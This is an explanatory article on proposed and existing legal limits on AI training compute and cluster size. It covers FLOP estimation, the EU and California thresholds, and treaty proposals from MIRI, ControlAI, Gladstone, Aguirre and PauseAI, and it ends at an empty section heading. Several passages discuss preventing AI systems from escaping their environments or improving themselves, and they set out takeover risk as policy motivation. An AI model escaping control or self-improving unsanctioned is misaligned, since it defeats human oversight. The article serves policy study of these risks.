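# Legal Caps on AI Training Compute and Cluster Size

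## What a compute cap limits

A compute cap is a legal limit on how much computation a developer may use to train one artificial intelligence (AI) model, on the size of the computer cluster used for the training, or on both. Supporters propose caps because the most capable models have generally come from the largest training runs, which need thousands of specialised chips that a government can in principle find and count. A cap would make training above the limit illegal, whereas existing laws in the European Union and California use training compute only to decide which developers must test their models, publish information or notify an authority.

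A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training produces the model by adjusting these numbers. A program feeds the model text in tokens, which are pieces about the length of a short word. The model predicts the next token, and the program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. This happens trillions of times. A compute cap limits the amount of arithmetic used in this process.

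### Units of computation

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to produce it. These totals are so large that they are usually written as powers of ten. The number 10^24 is a one followed by 24 zeros, and 10^25 is ten times as large.

FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a chip or cluster. Total FLOP is the average speed multiplied by the running time. Many documents write "FLOPs" for the total and "FLOPS" for the speed, so readers may need to check which one a proposal limits.

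Analysts usually compare chip speeds with that of the H100, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, put the H100's peak speed at about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process. Since data centres hold a mixture of chips, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would give the same performance.

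For a large training run, developers link many chips into a cluster with fast network connections. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s over 72 days, and Epoch AI calculates that the cluster needed 27 megawatts of installed power. No cluster runs at its peak speed for long, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. A run's utilisation is the share of the cluster's peak speed that it achieves, typically 30 to 50% for large runs.

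A cluster's training performance depends on more than raw computing speed. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) note that memory speed or the bandwidth between chips can keep a cluster far below its theoretical capacity. They would use these measures for secondary checks, since FLOP and FLOP/s are clearer triggers for a legal rule.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

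The first method works from the design of the model and the amount of data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, which adds four. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the methods behind its database, includes another factor for developers who run through the same data more than once.

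DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, makes a convenient example because its developer published the inputs. It is a "mixture of experts" model, which sends each token through only a part of its network. Of its 671 billion parameters, 37 billion are active for any one token, according to DeepSeek (2024), and only the active ones do arithmetic. The company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so:

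6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Epoch AI's own figure for the model is 3.4 × 10^24. Entering all 671 billion parameters by mistake would give about 6 × 10^25, which is eighteen times too high and would wrongly place the model above the EU's reporting threshold of 10^25.

The second method works from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Llama 3.1 405B was trained for 72 days (6.2 million seconds) on 16,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP/s. At an assumed utilisation of 40%, this comes to about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which agrees with Epoch AI's estimate.

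The DeepSeek run shows where the hardware method can go wrong. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million chip-hours for the main training stage, or 9.6 billion chip-seconds. It used H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips but similar arithmetic speed. At the 16-bit peak and 30 to 50% utilisation, the total is between 2.9 and 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which includes the estimate from the first formula. But DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit form, where the peak is twice as high. An estimator who used the 8-bit peak with the same utilisation would get 5.8 to 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The first formula implies that the chips ran at about 17% of their 8-bit peak.

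For this reason, Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has the details. But a regulator may find the hardware method more useful, because an inspector can observe chips and running time from outside, while the parameter and token counts are in the developer's files. The total also depends on counting conventions. Epoch AI counts a combined multiply-and-add step as two operations and gives an 8-bit operation the same weight as a 16-bit one. A statute that didn't specify both conventions would invite a dispute over a factor of about two.

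Estimates become much less certain when a developer publishes neither set of inputs. Epoch AI's 90% range is a factor of three in either direction for its best estimates and a factor of 31 for its most speculative ones, including its estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. This uncertainty could make it unclear whether a model crosses a legal threshold. For GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model, one Epoch AI list gives 2.1 × 10^26 and another gives 6.4 × 10^25, on opposite sides of California's threshold of 10^26. Outside estimates are good enough for charting a trend, but an authority would need the developer's own records or access to the machines to enforce a cap.

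### Why policy counts compute

A cap on training compute is an indirect way to limit what an AI model can do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence (AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks), says it would ideally limit abilities directly. But nobody can test a model before it exists, and testing a dangerous enough model after training may be too late. A developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens before training starts, so both the developer and a regulator can calculate the total compute in advance, and the regulator can stop a run while it is under way.

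Compute also depends on physical goods that few companies make. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that produces Nvidia's chips, made between one and two million H100s in 2024. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose tracking such chips from the factory onwards through a global registry, custody records and identity checks on buyers. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) already give a rough breakdown by country in *The Epoch Brief*, reporting that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

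Chips are much easier to trace than data or ideas, but export rules without a registry have let a large number through. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises an estimate that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing capacity.

The third reason is that compute has tracked capability. To estimate the training compute of models whose developers disclose nothing, Epoch AI fits curves that relate benchmark scores to compute in models where it knows both, then reads off the compute from the scores. When it applied the method to models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Training compute varies by many orders of magnitude between models, so this is a strong relationship. However, it holds only among models built with similarly efficient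 methods. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2, the predecessor of DeepSeek-V3, was 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24, so the model scored as well as one with several times its compute. Test scores are also an imperfect guide to danger, and Al Ramiah and colleagues call compute a "pragmatic, albeit indirect, proxy" for risk.

### Ceilings, cluster limits and reporting thresholds

A training ceiling is a maximum on the training compute of one model, above which training is forbidden.

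A cluster limit caps the number of chips, or the total FLOP/s, that anyone may link together or hold at one site. It applies regardless of how the owner uses the equipment. It helps enforce a ceiling on training compute because a forbidden run takes longer on a smaller cluster, which gives inspectors more chances to notice it. MIRI, whose draft treaty would forbid runs above 10^24 FLOP, calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach that threshold. MIRI assumes that each chip sustains 10^15 FLOP/s, which is all of its 16-bit peak or half of its 8-bit peak. At 40% of the 16-bit peak, the run would take five years.

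A reporting threshold leaves training legal at any scale and attaches duties to models or clusters above a certain size. The existing rules are of this kind:

- The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. As Al Ramiah and colleagues note, the Commission can revise the number without a full new law.
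- California's SB 53, which the state enacted in 2025, applies to developers of models above 10^26 operations and includes later fine-tuning in the count. They must publish information about the model's safety and report critical incidents to the state.
- US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to tell the federal government about training runs above 10^26 operations. Owners of clusters with a capacity above 10^20 FLOP/s had to report those too. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

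None of these rules forbids training. A developer that filed every report and met every duty could still train a model of any size.

The executive order's reporting threshold for clusters, 10^20 FLOP/s, corresponds to 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster reaches the order's reporting threshold for training runs, 10^26 FLOP, in 29 days. The order thus covered clusters that could train a reportable model within about a month. The owner of a smaller cluster could train the same model more slowly, and would have had to report the run but not the cluster.

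### The scale of training compute

The table sets some of Epoch AI's estimates beside the two thresholds in force.

| Model or rule | Date of model | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | December 2024 | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| *EU AI Act threshold* | | 10^25 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| *SB 53 threshold* | | 10^26 |
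| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 |

Training compute for the most advanced language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a fixed threshold that covers only a few models at first soon covers many. Epoch AI has counted 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and could not rule out another 22. xAI's Grok 4 had the largest published compute estimate in its data as of September 2025. Epoch AI expects tens to hundreds of models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030.

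There seem to be no comparable public estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026, only commentators' guesses. The closest substitute is a general statement from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, reports that Anthropic's frontier models have mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and often considerably less, including post-training (the further training of an existing model). A reply to the post adds that the claim covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, so the largest may have used more. The statement is second-hand and gives no figure for any single model. If it is right, some of the strongest models of 2026 used at most a fifth of Grok 4's estimated compute and fell below SB 53's threshold.

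The most likely explanation is algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods and data that lower the compute needed for a given capability. MIRI cites a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues in which this requirement falls about threefold each year, and adds that more recent data suggest a much faster rate. Differences between companies at any one time also matter. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models of the same year, and that some observers suspect xAI lacked its rivals' better methods.

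Analysts combine hardware and methods in a single quantity, effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year

If efficiency triples each year, it improves by a factor of 27 in three years. A run of 10^24 FLOP at the end of that period has an effective compute of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP in base-year terms. If the base year is 2023, a developer in 2026 could match GPT-4 with about a twentieth of the training compute that OpenAI used, so a cap set at 10^24 FLOP in 2023 would by then allow a model as capable as GPT-4.

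## Who has proposed caps, and the case each makes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made one of the first prominent calls for a compute cap. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little, and a week later he called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs. He wanted governments to shut down the large clusters, track sales of AI chips and cap the compute anyone could use to train an AI system. They would then lower the cap over the years to offset more efficient training methods.

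He did not specify a number for the cap. He expected that a superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and he thought that learning to build one safely could take decades. He also thought no one could calculate in advance which system would become superhuman. The essay drew the most attention for saying that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

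### The first treaty with a number

Later in 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil turned the idea into a draft Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence. Miotti founded and directs ControlAI, a non-profit that works to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. Under the treaty, each state would prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of civilian and military AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP. Regulation would begin at a lower "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP. Anyone developing or using a system between the two thresholds would have to show that they followed safeguards, such as information security, risk assessments and outside audits.

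This ceiling was below the frontier from the start. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training compute was 21 times as high. Because the treaty covers possession and use as well as training, a state that joined would have had to take GPT-4 out of service. The treaty also bans human-level AI and superintelligence, however little compute they need. Miotti and Wasil describe the compute levels as imperfect proxies. Member states would review them in Geneva at least once a year.

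The moratorium has no expiry date. A new international agency would study how to control highly powerful AI. The agency could lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that it could build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Only two states need to ratify the treaty for it to enter into force. Either could leave with six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.

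The draft defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers now do most large-scale training in 16-bit or 8-bit form, so the definition, read literally, might exclude much of the arithmetic in a modern run. The draft also requires states to declare "large concentrations" of advanced hardware but, as one early reader pointed out, doesn't say how large.

### Licences below, a ban above

In 2022 the US State Department hired Gladstone AI, a small American consultancy, to assess the security risks of advanced AI. Gladstone published its action plan in March 2024, but the department did not adopt it. Gladstone recommended that Congress create a federal AI agency and make it illegal to train models above a set limit on compute. The agency would choose the limit, and Gladstone suggested one just above the compute of the leading models of the time, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. Developers would need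 government permission to train and deploy models above a second, lower threshold. The agency could raise the limit as evidence of safety accumulated, or lower it if existing models turned out to have dangerous capabilities.

Gladstone's plan requires a licence above one compute threshold and sets a ban at a higher one. Licensing lets a government monitor companies and impose conditions on them as they near the ban, and companies can continue to build larger models for a while.

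Miotti and several co-authors used the same structure in October 2024 in *A Narrow Path*, a much longer plan with three phases. In the first, countries would pass laws and set up institutions to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, they would build an international oversight system that could withstand rivalry between states. In the third, researchers would develop a science of intelligence and methods for building powerful AI under human control. Miotti also explained the plan in *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview that covers self-improving AI and the monitoring of training runs.

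The 20-year phase rests on four conditions:

- No AI system improves other AI systems.
- No system can break out of the environment in which its developer runs it.
- Developers build no "unbounded" systems, meaning systems whose abilities they cannot limit and predict in advance.
- No system becomes general enough to reach superhuman level across most tasks.

Compute limits serve the fourth condition. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals for international agreements, lists the limits in the April 2025 edition of the plan. Training above 10^25 FLOP would need a licence, and training above 10^27 FLOP would be illegal. A developer would need a further licence to increase an existing model's capabilities by modifying it, regardless of the compute used.

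Critics of the plan have focused more on its conditions and regulators than on its numbers. One argued that the conditions would be costly and the measures needed to meet them unpopular. Another examined how the plan would work in China. The plan gives national regulators the power to shut down training runs, revoke licences permanently and prosecute offenders, and it assumes that they would be reasonably independent of political decisions. That assumption is risky in a one-party state, where the same regulators would have to enforce the ceiling against companies the government favours.

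Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, gave a different reason for the same ceiling in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. Current systems may have one or two of these to a high degree. A system with all three at the level of top human experts could replace people wholesale, and its successors could run hundreds of times faster than a human mind. Aguirre would keep AI as a tool by stopping developers from combining all three.

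His hard limits are 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP/s for the speed at which a trained system may run. Licensing starts at a hundredth of each figure. The ban would have to be international, because a developer could escape a local one by moving, and it would last until states agreed to lift it.

### A pause until developers can show safety

Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed a "Compute Pause Button" in 2025 to temporarily halt training above a compute threshold. Most of their paper is about how to build the means to impose this halt. They cite a forecast that leading laboratories could cross critical danger levels as early as 2027 or 2028, and conclude that governments need those means in place before they decide to use them.

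One way the button could work is "offline licensing", which gives each AI chip a fixed budget of operations. When the budget runs out, the chip stops or slows down sharply until its owner gets a new licence from a regulator or treaty body. In normal times the authority could renew licences automatically. It could start a pause by refusing to renew them, and even chips bought years earlier and kept offline would then run out of budget. A version in firmware, the basic software built into a chip, could be ready within about a year, but a well-resourced owner might tamper with it. Tamper-proof hardware would take several years of research. Al Ramiah and colleagues say they do not assume the political will exists.

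Joep Meindertsma, a co-author, founded PauseAI, an international campaign group. PauseAI asks for a treaty and an international agency that would allow the training of general systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if their safety can be guaranteed. It has used 10^25 FLOP as one test of "more powerful", although GPT-4 itself exceeds that level. The pause has no fixed length because it depends on this technical guarantee, and PauseAI also wants such systems to be under democratic control before training resumes.

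*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which reviews the treaty proposals made since 2023, recommends a milder "conditional" treaty. Training above a similar compute threshold would remain legal under strict oversight, and the overseers could order a pause if they judged the risk unacceptable. The overseers would therefore be responsible for finding the danger, whereas PauseAI's scheme would require the developer to prove a model safe before training it.

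### MIRI's agreement to halt

The most detailed proposal is the draft agreement in MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025). It continues Yudkowsky's line of argument, and parts of it are almost identical to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which is on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares.

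The agreement would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22 FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither. Post-training would have a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP. According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a run at the main ceiling would cost around a million dollars, which many universities and small companies could afford. People could keep using models from before the agreement, including larger ones, and could post-train them with up to 10^23 FLOP. This is much more lenient than the 2023 treaty with the same ceiling, which also outlaws possession and use.

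The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its executive council. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. These estimates are rough and date from 2025, but they weaken the case for relying on a ceiling in American law alone, as Gladstone's first steps would. Members would start with export controls, diplomacy and sanctions to deal with countries outside the agreement, and could go on to disrupt a project heading for superintelligence.

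Scher and colleagues begin their case for such a strict agreement with the size of the risk. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at all tasks. They argue that governments refuse to accept far smaller risks in nuclear power and other industries. Readers who doubt the survey because the respondents have no track record to forecast from can still accept a weaker argument, that even a one-in-a-hundred chance makes the expected loss enormous.

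They also argue for stopping early, because nobody can reliably predict at what scale dangerous abilities will appear. Once a model exists that can do catastrophic harm just by running, governments have to control inference as well as training, which means intruding on every data centre that might hold a copy. The same applies to a model that can automate much of AI research, because it could find more efficient algorithms and make up for the limits on hardware. Delay also lets more chips spread around the world and gives states time to build secret facilities.

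Finally, they argue that algorithmic progress would continue under a ceiling, so the agreement would also restrict research that advances general AI capabilities. None of the other proposals covered here relies as heavily on restricting research, and this is probably the hardest part of the agreement to accept. Scher and colleagues themselves say that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

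The halt would last as long as necessary, "potentially decades". They suggest several conditions for ending it:

- alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, has a record of solving its problems over a number of years;
- experts agree that the methods work for superintelligence;
- strong controls exist on misuse and on the spread of dangerous models;
- a globally monitored project is in place to develop AI with due caution.

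World leaders might add their own conditions, for example on unemployment or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially. But it might also prove too short, and it's easier to end a long halt early than to extend a short one.

They acknowledge that under their proposal the world would go without beneficial AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and the monitoring powers could help an authoritarian government. They think uncontrolled development carries a greater risk of authoritarianism, because a handful of people could end up controlling a superintelligence. They also acknowledge that no government is ready to sign, so they describe stages that begin with transparency measures.

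### The levels side by side

The table adds the 2023 treaty to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison. "Regulated" means requiring a licence in *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's essay, approval and monitoring in MIRI's agreement, and proof of safeguards in the treaty.

| Proposal | Ban on training above (FLOP) | Regulated above (FLOP) | Ban on speed above (FLOP/s) | Speed regulated above (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
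| Miotti and Wasil's treaty (2023) | 10^24 | 10^21 | no figure | no figure |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 | 10^17 |
| Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 | 10^18 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 (disputable) | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^24; 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 | no figure | about 1.6 × 10^16 (16 H100s) |

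Koopmanschap and Barten label one column "Miotti", but it refers to the 2025 edition of *A Narrow Path*, not to Miotti's better-known treaty. A reader who confused the two would put the treaty's ceiling a thousand times too high.

They also classify the 10^25 FLOP figure in the paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues as a strict ceiling. However, that paper gives 10^25 as an example of the figures that regulatory proposals often cite, an "initial ceiling" that triggers "higher scrutiny" when a run crosses it. This is closer to a reporting threshold than to a ban, and the number is more an illustration than a demand. Koopmanschap is an author of both papers, though, so his label may well reflect what the team had in mind.

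Aguirre's figures in the speed columns apply to inference. He would limit the computation per second used to produce a system's outputs, because a model that runs much faster than a person can be dangerous even if it was trained with modest compute. The figures for *A Narrow Path* apply to computing facilities.

### How the purpose of a cap sets its number and end date

The proposed bans on training range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, mostly because their authors have different goals for the cap. The authors all fear much the same thing, a superhuman AI that people cannot control. None claims to know how much compute would be dangerous, so different estimates of that point can't explain the range.

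Yudkowsky and MIRI want an emergency halt. They reason that if any further step might be fatal, the ceiling should be at or below the level developers have already reached. MIRI does not consider today's frontier models dangerous in this sense, but it sets its ceiling far below them, partly to leave a margin for uncertainty and for better methods. DeepSeek-V3 used more than three times as much compute as MIRI's proposed agreement would allow. The halt would have no fixed end date because it would last until the danger had passed, and the proponents who see the most danger expect that to take the longest.

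Aguirre wants to keep AI systems of roughly the present kind and never build autonomous general intelligence unless people decide to. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would rule out present systems, so his has to be higher than the compute used to train them. He sets it at 10^27 FLOP, twice the largest published estimate for an existing model, Grok 4. The cap is meant to last, and whether to lift it is as much a political question as a technical one, because people might not want to be replaced by AGI even if it were proven safe.

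Proposals for a temporary pause set the cap at the state of the art when they are made. That is why PauseAI refers to GPT-4 and why 10^25 FLOP, the round number nearest to that model's estimated compute, comes up so often. The pause would end once safety had been demonstrated, so its length depends on the standard of proof. PauseAI's pause might be over in months if a regulator accepted a developer's own test results, but it could last as long as MIRI's halt if the regulator demanded the agreement among experts that MIRI asks for.

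A licensing ladder sets a lower threshold for requiring a licence and a higher one for a ban. A licence requirement at 10^25 FLOP would already have applied to dozens of models by Epoch AI's count, while a ban at 10^27 might not affect anyone yet. If Anthropic's reported statement about its training compute is right, the company could make most of its runs at least ten times as large before reaching the ban. This makes the ladder easier to introduce, because nobody has to give up a product or cancel a run on the first day. It also means that protection would depend mainly on how strictly the regulator grants licences, with the ban as a backstop. *A Narrow Path* uses 20 years as a planning period for building institutions and science, not as a forecast of how long safety will take.

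The effect of purpose is clearest in Miotti's own figures. His ceiling rose a thousandfold between the treaty and *A Narrow Path*. Growth in frontier training compute explains little of this, since the treaty's ceiling was already a twentieth of GPT-4's compute when he and Wasil wrote it. The more likely explanation is that the treaty was a moratorium, whereas the later plan allows development to continue under licence and bans only the largest training runs.

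### An exemption for one laboratory

Some early proposals would have let one organisation train above the cap. In their policy paper *Taking Control* (October 2023), Miotti and Wasil combined a global cap with a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), a high-security laboratory that governments would run jointly and that would be exempt from the cap. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) lists the paper among academic arguments for a training compute threshold, alongside much milder ideas such as a national registry of large models and identity checks on computing providers' customers.

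Jason Hausenloy, Miotti and Claire Dennis argued for the laboratory in a separate paper that month. They argued that if MAGIC were the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, companies and countries would not race each other to build it, and researchers could work slowly and securely. Countries would have a reason to sign because members would share the benefits. Researchers also need to learn how to control powerful systems, and some of that research may require building them.

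When Miotti and Wasil published their treaty, which does not mention MAGIC, a commenter welcomed the omission and argued that exempting MAGIC undermined the whole case for a cap. The commenter reasoned that a cap is needed because nobody knows how to build AGI safely, whether at OpenAI, in the US military or in an international consortium. If the cap is so low that training somewhat above it is certainly safe, countries will want exemptions for their own critical projects too. But if the cap is high enough that training above it might be unsafe, MAGIC should not exceed it either. The commenter added that people can accept a rule with no exceptions "because otherwise we will all die", but have less reason to accept one that stops everybody except a favoured group.

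The strength of this objection depends on where the danger comes from. If accidents would come mainly from haste, poor security and competition, then who develops the system matters, and one careful laboratory is safer than ten in a race. The objection holds if training itself produces systems with goals nobody chose or can check, because careful staff and tight security would then help much less. The dilemma also leaves out a middle case, in which a joint laboratory goes above the cap in small steps and stops at the first bad sign, which competing companies can't do without risking falling behind. That would give some protection, provided that the signs appear before the catastrophe.

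Yudkowsky ruled out exceptions for governments and militaries from the beginning. He considered only one carve-out, for systems trained solely on biology problems and not on internet text, and was willing to drop it if it complicated matters. MIRI's agreement also invites carve-outs, for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. These carve-outs depend on what a model is for, so they avoid the objection to MAGIC, but an inspector would have to confirm that a "medical" model was not a general one.

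Scher and colleagues consider a joint global project as an alternative to a halt but reject it for now, because they say nobody knows how to align advanced AI, "including regulators or an international standards body". However, they also list a globally monitored development project as a possible condition for lifting the restrictions. Their disagreement with MAGIC's supporters is therefore largely about timing. MAGIC could have started work as soon as the cap took effect, while the project in MIRI's plan would have to wait for years of successful alignment research.

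## What counts toward a training run's total

A ceiling of 10^24 or 10^27 FLOP has no definite meaning until the law specifies which operations count. Developers rarely build a model in a single run. They may start with an existing model's parameters, known as its weights, and train them further, or use a large model to write training text for a smaller one. If an inspector counted only the last run, a developer could split a forbidden project into several legal runs, or do most of the computation on a model it never releases.

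The broadest counting rule is in *Compute accounting technical details*, an appendix to Aguirre's essay. It defines training compute as all computation that could have changed the model's output if its result had been different. This includes data preparation. If some data came from another AI model, the count continues back through that model's own training and stops only where a person has significantly changed the input.

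California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53, 2025) counts the original run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer toward the total. The law gives little further detail.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count compute towards the EU AI Act's reporting threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Developers should include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, apart from a list of exceptions. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will enforce the Act according to them.

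In MIRI's draft agreement, Scher and colleagues count any process that optimises a model's parameters toward the total, and they set a separate limit for post-training. Aguirre and MIRI want a ban, which would give developers much more reason to exploit a gap in the count than the reporting thresholds of SB 53 and the EU AI Act do.

The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the precision of its number format. MIRI uses either the actual number of operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so a developer can't lower its total by switching formats.

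### Pre-training and fine-tuning

Pre-training is the long first run on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. All four rules cover both, but it's harder to decide who is responsible when different companies do each.

The European Commission treats everything the original developer does after the start of pre-training as work on the same model, so the developer's own fine-tuning adds to the total. If another company modifies the model, that company normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The Commission chose a relative limit because the same modification takes more compute on a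 larger model. It thought few modifications would pass the one-third mark in 2025 but expected the number to grow.

The one-third test is a reasonable way to assign paperwork, but it would be a weak basis for a ban. A company could take a model just under the ceiling and add 30% to its training compute without becoming responsible for the result. Another company could then do the same, because the test applies to each modification separately.

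California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a separate, fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning a model the bill already covered, according to the California Assembly's analysis. Aguirre's rule needs no separate threshold because it always adds the base model's total compute to that of the fine-tuning, regardless of who did each part.

### Reinforcement learning

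In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts at a task, and a program or a second model scores them. Training then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The run therefore uses compute both to generate attempts and to learn from them. Under the approximation behind the first of the two training-compute formulas, generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six.

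When a model trains on text it writes itself, writing each token takes two operations per parameter, and learning from a token takes six. If the model learns from every token it writes, writing adds a third to the compute used for learning. But if it learns from only one token in ten, it uses 20 operations per parameter on writing for every six on learning. Writing is then 77% of the total, so a count limited to parameter updates would leave out most of the run's compute.

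Aguirre's rule clearly counts the compute a model uses to write text during reinforcement learning. The Commission's rule probably does too, since it covers private text that a model generates for training, including text the developer discards. SB 53 and MIRI's draft mention reinforcement learning but don't distinguish writing the text from updating the model, so a developer could argue that the writing is inference and doesn't count. The Commission exempts the compute used to train a separate scoring model.

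The gap matters more as developers spend a larger share of their compute on reinforcement learning. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, reports that pre-training compute has become a weaker guide to capability, partly because of newer methods such as reinforcement learning. It also notes that only DeepSeek, among the makers of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had published details of its training methods and compute.

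Even for DeepSeek, the share of compute used for later training is uncertain. Scher and colleagues put the total for its reasoning model R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek built R1 largely through reinforcement learning on the base version of DeepSeek-V3. Subtracting Epoch AI's figure of 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP for V3 leaves 6 × 10^23 FLOP for the later training, or 15% of R1's total. Because the R1 figure is rounded, the share could be anywhere from 3% to 24%. The share at the leading companies has probably risen since R1 came out in January 2025, but this comparison doesn't measure the increase.

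### Synthetic data and distillation

Synthetic data is training material that a model generates. In distillation, a developer uses a large "teacher" model's outputs to train a smaller "student". The student can acquire much of the teacher's ability with far less compute. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, use the term "distillation loophole" for counting the compute used to train the student but not the teacher.

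The Commission closes only part of this loophole. If a developer privately generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. But it need not count the compute used to train the teacher, the model that generated them. Casper and his co-authors praised a draft of the guidelines for counting the teacher's training compute, but the final version exempts it. Aguirre counts the compute used both to train the teacher and to generate its samples.

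SB 53 mentions neither. Both also seem to fall outside MIRI's definition of a training run, because generating text does not change the model's parameters. But MIRI's draft requires developers to submit their training data for any run above 10^22 FLOP and to use only methods on an approved list. The authority could keep distillation off the list.

Casper and colleagues illustrate the loophole with DeepSeek-V3, which learned partly from R1. The widely quoted $6 million training budget for V3 leaves out the cost of R1. But the released R1 was made by further training V3's base model, so adding the two totals would count the base model's pre-training twice. A law that includes teacher models in the total would need to count each run only once.

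A cap based on Aguirre's rule would also need to limit which earlier models' compute counts. AI models have written some of the text on the web, so on a strict reading of the rule, the total for a new model trained on recent web pages would include the compute of every model that wrote any of them. That total could exceed the cap before training began.

The Commission avoids this problem by exempting publicly available synthetic data, which developers may be unable to distinguish from other public text. But this creates another loophole, since a developer could publish its teacher model's output and then train on it. Casper and colleagues would also exempt open resources, but suggest counting any that the same developer released shortly before the project began, for example within six months.

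### Discarded trial runs

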